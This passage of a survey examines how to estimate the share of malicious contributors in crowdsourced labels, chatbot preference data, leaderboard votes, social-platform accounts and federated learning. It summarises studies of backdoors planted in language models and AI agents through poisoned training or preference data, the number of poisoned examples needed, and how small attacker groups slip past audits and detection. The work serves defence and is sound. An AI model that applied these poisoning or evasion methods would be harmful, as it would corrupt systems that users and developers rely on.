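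A saboteur who gives wrong answers is not a spammer by this definition. A worker who is right 20% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.36, the same as an honest worker who is right 80% of the time. Raykar and Yu intend this, because the Dawid–Skene method can detect consistent liars and reverse their answers, which makes those answers useful. To estimate the malicious share, a collector would need the sign of $s_j + t_j - 1$, which squaring removes. Even with the sign, a saboteur who lies on only a few chosen items would have a positive value and look honest.

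Raykar and Yu's program, SpEM, starts from the assumption that every worker is a spammer and uses the labels to estimate how strong that assumption should be for each one. It removes workers for whom the strength passes a threshold. In simulations with five good workers and up to 100 spammers, it found almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for the Dawid–Skene method with a simple cut-off. A lower threshold removes more workers and so raises the count of spammers. Raykar and Yu set the threshold at a tenth of the number of items the worker had labeled.

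### Workers who collude

Jagabathula and colleagues assume that most workers are honest and look for workers whose disagreements with others are unusual. They don't assume that attackers follow any statistical model.

For each contested task, their first algorithm splits one penalty point equally among the workers who answered "yes" and another among those who answered "no". If nine people say "yes" and one says "no", each of the nine gets 1/9 of a point and the dissenter gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty across their tasks.

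Colluders can defeat this algorithm by concentrating on the same tasks. Suppose five colluders give the wrong answer to each of 100 tasks, and each task also gets correct answers from three of the 60 honest workers. The colluders make up only 8% of the workers but outnumber the honest ones five to three on every task. Each colluder averages 0.20 points and each honest worker 0.33, so the algorithm ranks all the honest workers as more suspicious than the colluders.

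The second algorithm gives each penalty to one worker on that side, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible, and then adds up each worker's points. The five colluders share 100 points, or 20 each. The 60 honest workers also share 100 points, which is fewer than two each. The colluders now stand out because a few workers are responsible for many disputes.

All such methods have limits. In the simplest case, one attacker always gives the opposite answer to one honest worker, and nothing in the labels shows which of them is lying. Jagabathula and colleagues show that, in some arrangements of tasks, k attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, even if the honest workers never make a mistake. Attackers can also do a minimum amount of damage against any method of combining labels that ignores workers' identities. If ten honest workers label every task, 100 attackers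 can corrupt at least five answers.

When there are more than two possible answers, agreement on wrong answers can help distinguish colluders from careless workers. Two careless workers who pick at random among four wrong answers will choose the same one a quarter of the time, while colluders can choose the same one every time. Attackers who know this could disagree on purpose, though they would then have less influence on the final answer. The collector also has to work out which answers are wrong. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) estimates workers' skills, their intentions and the true answers together. Its method identifies skilled workers mainly by their tendency to agree with each other on most tasks, whereas unskilled workers answer more or less arbitrarily. Colluders also agree with each other, so agreement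 alone can't distinguish them from skilled workers.

#### A few trusted ratings

The collector can manage without an honest majority by doing some of the rating. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a setting in which workers rate the quality of many items, and a manager who wants the best ones also rates a few. Dishonest workers can collude and may know how the honest ones behave.

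If at least a share 1 − α of raters are honest and roughly agree, they form a cluster of at least that size. There can be at most 1/(1 − α) separate clusters that large, so when 80% of raters are malicious, the manager has at most five to check. The manager can then rate a few items to find out which cluster to trust. Without those ratings, the manager couldn't identify the honest cluster, because a malicious majority could form another that is just as consistent but prefers different items.

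Two raters have seldom rated the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It first fills in the missing ratings, using the fact that people who agree have similar rows in the table of raters and items. The number of ratings needed from each worker, and from the manager, doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. But the number the guarantee requires from each worker is proportional to 1/(1 − α)³, where α is the malicious share, so a crowd that is 80% malicious requires 64 times as many ratings per worker as one that is 20% malicious.

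Like the list of models described earlier, this method must be given an upper limit on α. It averages the ratings of the (1 − α)n raters who best match the manager's ratings, so it returns a list of good items but does not estimate how many raters were dishonest.

### What the methods find among real workers

Raykar and Yu ran SpEM on six datasets, five of them from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and similar sources and one from volunteers. It removed these workers:

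| Task | Workers | Removed as spammers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two species of blue bird apart | 39 | 11 | 28% |
| Comparing definitions of a word | 97 | 12 | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 164 | 12 | 7% |
| Putting two events in order | 76 | 3 | 4% |
| Judging whether economic news is positive (volunteers) | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Judging the emotion of headlines | 38 | 1 | 3% |

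Nobody knows how many of these workers were really spammers, let alone malicious. The bird photographs gave the highest share, probably because few people can tell an indigo bunting from a blue grosbeak. The people who collected the news dataset remembered one volunteer who received a low rank. They called him quirky, said he had debated the meaning of the question, and thought he had changed how he labeled at least once.

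Many workers also label too few items for a firm judgment. Half of the workers on the sentence task labeled 20 items or fewer. For a worker who guesses on 20 items, ten of each kind, $s_j + t_j - 1$ has a standard error of 0.22 even when the true answers are known.

Jagabathula and colleagues analysed two of the same datasets. In the event-ordering data, seven of the workers their algorithms removed gave answers that were nearly independent of the truth, while SpEM had removed three workers. In the sentence data, they found four such workers and SpEM had removed 12. The comparison is imperfect because Jagabathula and colleagues examined only the workers they had removed, at most ten per run. But neither method gives consistently higher numbers, so the difference isn't just that one of them is stricter.

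Jagabathula and colleagues also found workers who gave almost every item the same label. In a dataset of documents that workers judged relevant or irrelevant, two people answered "relevant" every time. About 83% of the items were relevant, so they may have chosen this answer to get paid without doing the work. But a perfect worker who labeled only three items would also have had a 57% chance of answering "relevant" to all of them. Other workers were accurate on one kind of item and inaccurate on the other. In a dataset of tweets, Jagabathula and colleagues attribute this to different opinions about what counts as positive.

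Removing suspicious workers made the final labels 9.8% more accurate on average over the five datasets and six ways of combining labels. But the number removed is a poor guide to α. The researchers tried every number from one to ten and reported the one that gave the best accuracy against the true labels, which someone collecting real data would not have. The best number also depended on how they combined the labels. For the 68 workers who judged relevance, the best number was two for majority voting, six for the Dawid–Skene method, ten for a third method and none for a fourth.

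#### Simulated saboteurs

Researchers who add artificial attackers to an experiment know the true share and could check estimates against it, but they have mostly used these experiments to measure accuracy. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) adds up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. The two best methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though their results became more erratic as the number of saboteurs grew. Weighted majority voting normally does better than plain majority voting, but it did worse once saboteurs reached about 30%.

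Jagabathula and colleagues simulated 100 workers, about 30 of them malicious, and removed the ten that their algorithm ranked most suspicious. Between 70% and 94% of those removed were either attackers or honest workers with below-average accuracy. Because the algorithm always removed ten workers, it left roughly 20 or more attackers in place, and it would also have removed ten workers from a pool with no attackers.

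### Human feedback for language models

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Honest people often disagree about which answer is better, which makes attackers much harder to find.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject and gave them unlimited time. The students compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on aspects like reasoning and organization. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance), ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and was below zero in five of 20 comparisons.

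If honest people side with the majority 90% of the time and random voters do so 50% of the time, about 25 votes per person are enough to put the two groups four standard deviations apart. If honest people side with the majority only 55% of the time, it takes about 1,600 votes per person.

Estimating the share of random voters from the whole crowd needs fewer votes per person, but the estimate is very sensitive to the honest agreement rate. If the collector's figure for that rate is off by one percentage point, the estimate of α is off by 2.5 points in the first case and 20 in the second. An attacker can also choose to vote on open-ended questions, for which Zhao and colleagues note that any answer is defensible.

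#### Poisoned preference data

Some preference datasets have only one person's label on each item, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used such a dataset, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. The Dawid–Skene method can't be applied to this dataset because it needs several people's labels on the same item. Rando and Tramèr mention that having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers would make the process more robust.

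"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" simulated annotators who plant a backdoor by preferring harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The poisoned share, from 0.5% to 10% of labels, was chosen for the experiment. With 0.5% of labels poisoned, or 212 examples, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reliably survived the full training process only when about 5% of labels were poisoned. A smaller share was enough if training went on longer or the attacker targeted a single topic.

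These figures are shares of labels. By the formula in the first section, attackers who each submit ten times as many labels as other annotators could supply 5% of labels while making up only 0.5% of annotators.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest number of existing labels an attacker must reverse to steer a model toward a chosen behaviour. For a simplified type of model, they prove a lower bound on this number, which rises the more strongly the original data weigh against the target behaviour. They also consider an attacker who can reverse at most K labels, and describe conditions under which no such attack can succeed. A defender could use this result only after deciding what K to guard against. They cite earlier theoretical work in which the attacker adds new labels instead. In that setting, the number required grows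 in proportion to the size of the dataset, so success depends on the poisoned share.

Both studies therefore assume what share of the data the attacker poisons, and a defender would have to check that assumption. Rando and Tramèr's figures suggest this would be hard. A reward model trained on clean data disagreed with 27% of honest labels. If a defender had such a model and an attacker reversed 0.5% of the 42,500 labels at random, the disagreement rate would rise by 0.23 percentage points, about one standard error. At 5%, it would rise by 2.3 points, more than ten standard errors. But the defender would notice this rise only if they knew the honest rate to within about a point, and a new group of annotators or a new set of prompts could easily change that rate by that much. Testing the trained model on ordinary prompts would not help either, because its accuracy on them was unaffected even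 with 10% of the data poisoned.

#### Hostile ratings from users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users are even harder to check. Each user rates answers to their own questions, so usually nobody else rates the same answers, and the company doesn't choose the questions. In the simulation by Hillel and colleagues described at the start, the attacker upvoted only some of the answers to his own prompts, as many honest users do.

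A company could recover some of the missing information by having trusted reviewers check a sample of rated answers. The first formula in this section then applies, with the fraction of ratings the reviewers reject in place of the fraction of wrong answers to known questions. Honest users will often disagree with the reviewers too, so the company would also need to know the rate at which they do. If an attacker had submitted only a few hundred ratings among millions, a random sample would contain very few of them.

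### Votes on leaderboards

Leaderboards have an advantage over chatbot feedback because many people vote on the same models, so a site can compare each new voter's choices with past votes on the same pairs of models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Chatbot Arena does a version of this, treating each internet address as one user and looking for unusual patterns of ratings.

Suppose a model has won 40% of its comparisons. An honest voter who saw it 20 times would choose it about eight times, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so somebody who chose it all 20 times would be more than five standard deviations above the average. Choosing it three times out of three would be weak evidence, since an honest voter would do the same 6% of the time. Using the record of each pair helps, because if all three votes were against a rival that beats it 80% of the time, the probability would be only 0.8%.

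An attacker with many addresses can cast so few votes from each that no single address looks odd, but the votes' combined effect may still be visible. If a model's win rate rises from 40% to 43%, and honest voters haven't changed, attackers must account for at least 0.03/0.60, or 5%, of the votes on that model. This is the lower bound from the mathematical results. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of this bound is about 0.8 percentage points.

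In the simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, attackers had to supply between 0.7% and 8.9% of all votes on a top-five model to move it up or down within the top five. At 8.9%, the win rate of an evenly matched model would rise by about 13 standard errors. At 0.7%, which was enough to lift one model from fifth place to fourth, it would rise by 1.5 standard errors, too little for such a test to distinguish from chance.

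Attackers might be detectable by how rarely they vote. In the same simulations, they abstained unless they thought they had recognized the target model, so the attack that took 696 votes and 45,000 interactions produced a vote in about 1.5% of comparisons. A site that knew how often honest visitors abstain could test for this, but attackers could blend in by putting in the extra effort to cast ordinary votes on other models.

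New models are the most vulnerable because they have no voting history to compare with. They may also be the easiest to promote. Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to Chatbot Arena in October 2024, and a fifth of the responses came from a family of models released two days later. They infer that the site was showing these models more often to collect votes quickly. An attacker working for the developer would have needed far fewer comparisons to find the target model.

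The same experiment showed that automated votes could get past the site's bot checks. The researchers voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking. Their test didn't measure how many other votes on the site were automated.

#### Careless voters

Voters who click at random can change a ranking without meaning to. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, assumed they were honest, and replaced 10% with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved by five places, one up and one down. When they instead changed 10% of votes to favour a target model, each of the three rose by at least four places, and one went from 36th to 29th.

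Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the real share of careless voters, because nobody has studied what motivates the site's ordinary users. When two answers are equally good, a random vote also looks the same as an honest one. They suggest using all of a person's votes to rank the models and comparing that ranking with other people's, since people who disagree on single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This requires many votes from each person, so it would be of little use for people who visit once, and an attacker can make every account look like a one-time visitor.

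## Shares found on real platforms, and the harm small shares do

Large social networks regularly publish estimates of how many of their accounts are fake. These are among the few estimates of the share of malicious users in a real crowd, although a fake account isn't necessarily trying to poison a model.

### How platforms count fake accounts

The usual method is an audit. The platform draws a random sample of active accounts, and reviewers decide whether each one is fake. If they judge a fraction p̂ of n accounts to be fake, the 95% confidence interval for the whole platform is

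$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 360 of 9,000 reviewed accounts are fake, the estimate is 4.0%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. The platform's size hardly affects this margin, so reviewing 9,000 accounts works about as well on a platform with three billion accounts as on one with a million.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, but reviewers also make mistakes, which the Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for. If reviewers recognise half of the fakes and never label a genuine account as fake, the true share is 8%. If they recognise 80% of the fakes but wrongly label 3% of genuine accounts as fake, it is 1.3%. Both figures are far outside the interval.

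Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, estimates that less than 5% of the company's "daily active people" in the fourth quarter of 2025 consisted solely of violating accounts. These are accounts that Meta believes somebody intends to use to break its rules, including bots and spam. The estimate covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Reviewers check a limited sample and use considerable judgment, and encryption prevents them from seeing much of what happens on WhatsApp. Meta warns that the real number could differ significantly.

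Meta's figure counts people rather than accounts. Meta tries to match accounts with the same owner, and it leaves out anyone with at least one active account that follows the rules. Somebody with a genuine profile and 1,000 Sybil accounts therefore adds nothing to the figure if Meta links the accounts, though a defender worried about poisoning would want to count all 1,000. The number of people is also uncertain by about 3%, which is nearly as large as the share of violating accounts.

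In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta put fake accounts at about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. It also took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These are three-month totals, and Meta catches many fake accounts within minutes of their creation, so the fourth-quarter total does not mean that about a third of Facebook's monthly users are fake. The trade publication Social Media Today puts those users at more than three billion. Some fake accounts are also harmless, such as the personal profiles for a business or a pet that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes.

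The estimates can change without any change in the accounts. Meta attributes the latest rise in its company-wide figure to a new method, which uses updated signals and focuses on an account's most recent activity. Social Media Today reports that changes to reviewers' training have also affected Meta's measurements of prohibited content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), AI tools will help measure violating content in the next reports, which could shift those figures again.

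### The dispute over Twitter's figure

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July, partly because he believed the company had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter had long told regulators that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the active accounts to which it could show ads.

In posts that May, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said that reviewers checked thousands of randomly sampled accounts, using both public data and private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers. He argued that outsiders could not reproduce the estimate because they lacked the private data and didn't know which accounts Twitter counted as active.

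Musk's lawyers used Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scores how much an account behaves like a bot, to claim that a third of visible accounts were false or spam. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that this figure had no real meaning because the lawyers had not said which score they used as the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from three to two, on a scale of five, would label more people as bots.

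Suppose, for example, that 5% of accounts are bots. A cut-off of three catches 73% of the bots and 0.6% of the humans, so it flags 4.2% of all accounts. A cut-off of two catches 97% of the bots but also 11% of the humans, so it flags 15.3%. An analyst who knew these rates could correct either count to recover the 5%. Without them, the analyst's estimate depends heavily on the choice of cut-off.

The two sides were also counting different sets of accounts, since an account can be visible without being active. At a court hearing in September, Twitter's lawyer said that two firms working for Musk had estimated the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11%. Musk completed the purchase in October, so no trial tested any of these figures.

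### Fake reviews and unknown errors

People are poor at recognising fake hotel reviews, so Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, used a classifier instead of human judges. They trained it on real reviews and on fakes they had paid people to write, and it was right nearly 90% of the time. They ran it on reviews from six websites, including TripAdvisor, Yelp and Expedia, and corrected the results for its errors.

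The usual correction can fail when fakes are rare. If a classifier catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine reviews, but flags only 9% of all reviews on a site, the corrected share is negative. Ott and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model that treats both error rates as uncertain and can't return a share below zero.

They found that deception was increasing overall, but at different rates on different sites, and attributed the differences to how hard each site made it to post a fake. Leaving out people's first reviews lowered the estimated share of fakes. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves, because if the classifier makes the same mistakes everywhere, an error in its assumed false-positive rate moves the estimates for all sites in the same direction.

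The error rates depend on fakes that the researchers commissioned. Professional fakers may write differently, and nobody can check, because a real website never reveals which of its reviews were fake. Audits of accounts have the same weakness, because a platform can re-examine the cases in which it took action but not the fakes that no reviewer noticed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake, though this figure covers enforcement in general rather than fake accounts alone.

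In a simulation, the researcher knows who the attackers are and can count every miss, but has also decided how many attackers there are and how they behave. The 28% share of attackers in FLDetector's main tests, for instance, suited the design of one attack and is not an estimate of the share in a real system. A platform could get some of the benefits of both simulation and human review by adding known fakes to the reviewers' sample. This would measure how often reviewers miss fakes of that kind, but possibly not how often they miss better ones.

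### Realistic shares in federated learning

Experiments in federated learning usually assume many more attackers than the audits have found. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier work on attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

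Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of clients in a large system of phones. They set a lower limit of 0.01% for an attacker who controls the updates, because this requires breaking into each device. On Gboard's scale, those limits would still be a million phones and 100,000 phones. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which runs Gboard, so they know such systems well. But they based the limits on surveys and discussions with other experts, not on a count of actual attackers.

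Their argument is mostly about cost. A suitable phone costs about $25, so 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company behind an app could reach a share above 10%, but could probably also take over the server.

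Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks at the shares they considered realistic. With plain averaging, the model's accuracy was:

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data on 0.1% of clients | Control of updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is fair for corrupted data but too optimistic for the last column, where one client in 10,000 was enough to lower the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten percentage points. They themselves say that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company with competitors.

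Simple defences prevented most of the damage. With robust aggregators, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. One defence, *norm bounding*, shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also highly effective against corrupted data. Neither limit requires an estimate of α.

Defences that require an assumed number of malicious clients can easily do more harm than the attackers. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 clients contains an attacker about once in 200 rounds, so even an assumption of one attacker per round is nearly always too high. On CIFAR-10, with clients whose data differed, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. That loss is about ten times as large as the one caused by the attack on updates. The trimmed mean matched plain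 averaging.

These results don't cover backdoors, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the service keeps out Sybil accounts. Without that protection, attackers can use fake accounts instead of breaking into people's phones.

### What attackers pay

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces the disagreement about realistic shares to two kinds of attacker. Researchers who study *compromised* clients, which are real users' devices under an attacker's control, usually assume a share below 1%. Those who study *fake* clients, which an attacker adds to the system, assume more than 10%.

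Fake clients are much cheaper. Mozaffari and colleagues suppose that an attacker can rent a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that one device in 100 runs the application under attack. A fake client then costs $1. A compromised client with real data costs $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find one. At these prices, 100 compromised clients cost $10,000, while 112 fake ones cost $112. Either would make up about 10% of a system that began with 1,000 clients. (The attacker needs more fakes because they increase the total.)

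Compromised clients do more damage, since the attacker can use their data to design better false updates. On CIFAR-10, with the coordinate-wise median as the aggregator, 10% fake clients reduced accuracy to 49% and 10% compromised clients reduced it to 33%. In a similar experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the median reached 84% without an attack. But an attacker can get most of the benefit by combining a few compromised clients with many fake ones. When 20% of clients were malicious, the results were:

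| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so a few hundred dollars did almost as much damage as $20,000. The prices are assumptions, and Mozaffari and colleagues acknowledge that they vary widely between applications. A well-protected service could make fake clients, and therefore this attack, expensive.

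A realistic share therefore depends on the size of the crowd as well as the price of an account. At $1 each, an attacker with $1,000 can add 1,000 fake clients. They would make up half of a system with 1,000 honest clients, but only one in a million clients on a system the size of Gboard. If the damage depended only on the attackers' share, a large enough crowd would be safe from any attacker with a limited budget.

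### Number or share

A large crowd gives no such protection against some attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model an amount of text in keeping with its size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

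The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but in none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack was just as effective when the share was more than 20 times smaller. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

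An attacker might be able to supply far more than 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset, roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a given number of poisoned examples succeeded. But the backdoors were all fairly simple, and in one test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. They did not check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training.

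*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) more directly compares the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data. The backdoor it studies makes an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, perform a hidden harmful action when a trigger is present. The researchers fine-tuned one model with four billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

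No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples instead, they found no steady trend. Chance also played a large part near the threshold. In four runs that differed only in their random seeds, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

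The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor performed the harmful action on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The attacker in this study trains the whole model, so he can choose any mixture. A contributor to a crowd-sourced dataset would normally supply a small minority of it, and most backdoors stayed hidden when poisoned examples were not the majority.

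Other researchers have given their thresholds as shares. Rando and Tramèr reported that about 5% of preference labels had to be poisoned for a backdoor to reliably survive the full training process. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a threshold of 25 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the training set, for a small model that detects malicious prompts. Neither experiment shows whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because the amount of other data was fixed and the two rose together. Lelle also found that a larger model needed only about 15 poisoned examples, so the number isn't the same for every model.

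The malicious share clearly matters for some attacks. The error bounds for robust aggregators depend on the malicious share of clients, and an attacker who wants to change an average has to counter everyone else's contributions. In attacks on one class of data, as in the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues, the relevant share is the attacker's share of the influence on that class.

This suggests why backdoors behave differently. Honest users who label 1s correctly contradict an attacker who labels them as 7s, but hardly any honest data contain a backdoor's trigger, so hardly any contradict what the attacker teaches the model to do when the trigger appears. The result on hidden backdoors fits this explanation. In that experiment, the clean examples taught the model how to behave when the trigger was absent, and the balance between clean and poisoned examples did matter.

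None of these studies tests the explanation directly. In the main fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, for instance, the training data always included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger for every poisoned example, and the additional clean data were ordinary, harmless requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data don't dilute the attack, but not what would happen if the most relevant honest examples greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

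### Attackers too few to measure

A group large enough to plant a backdoor can be much smaller than the error in an estimate of α. Suppose a million users each contribute one training example, and 250 of them (0.025%) work together to plant a backdoor. If 4% of all users appear to be fake, an audit of 9,000 users has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 users, which is 16 times the size of the group. The sample would contain two or three of the 250 on average, among about 360 other apparent fakes.

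The platform would have to review about 700,000 of the million users to bring the standard error down to half of the group's share. The reviewers would also have to be extremely consistent, because wrongly flagging one more genuine user in every 4,000 would raise the estimate by about as much as the whole group joining would.

Groups this small are also hard to detect with anomaly scores. In the earlier example of 251 attackers among a million users, a test could detect them only if their scores were about 2.5 standard deviations above those of honest users.

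The figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor planted in web text, so it may not apply to users' contributions. But even if a backdoor needed 1,000 poisoned examples, as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the attackers would be 0.1% of the million users, a quarter of the audit's margin, and could still escape notice.

If users may contribute unlimited examples, one account could send all 250, and an audit of 9,000 users would miss it 99% of the time. A limit of one example per user would force the attacker to run 250 accounts. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a fake client costs $1, which would put the total at $250, so the limit would only help much on a platform where accounts are expensive or hard to create.

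The same 250 attackers are harder to measure in a larger crowd. Among ten million users, they would be 0.0025%, while a 9,000-user audit would still have a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. A platform that grew tenfold might also report a lower malicious share, although the backdoor would be just as likely to work.

Attacks without backdoors can also involve too few malicious users for the audit to measure. The malicious clients that lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten points were 0.01% of the total, a fortieth of the audit's margin of error. The audit is precise enough for attacks that need a substantial share of users. A defender choosing how many values to trim from 1,000 updates would make nearly the same choice whether α was 4.0% or 4.4%.
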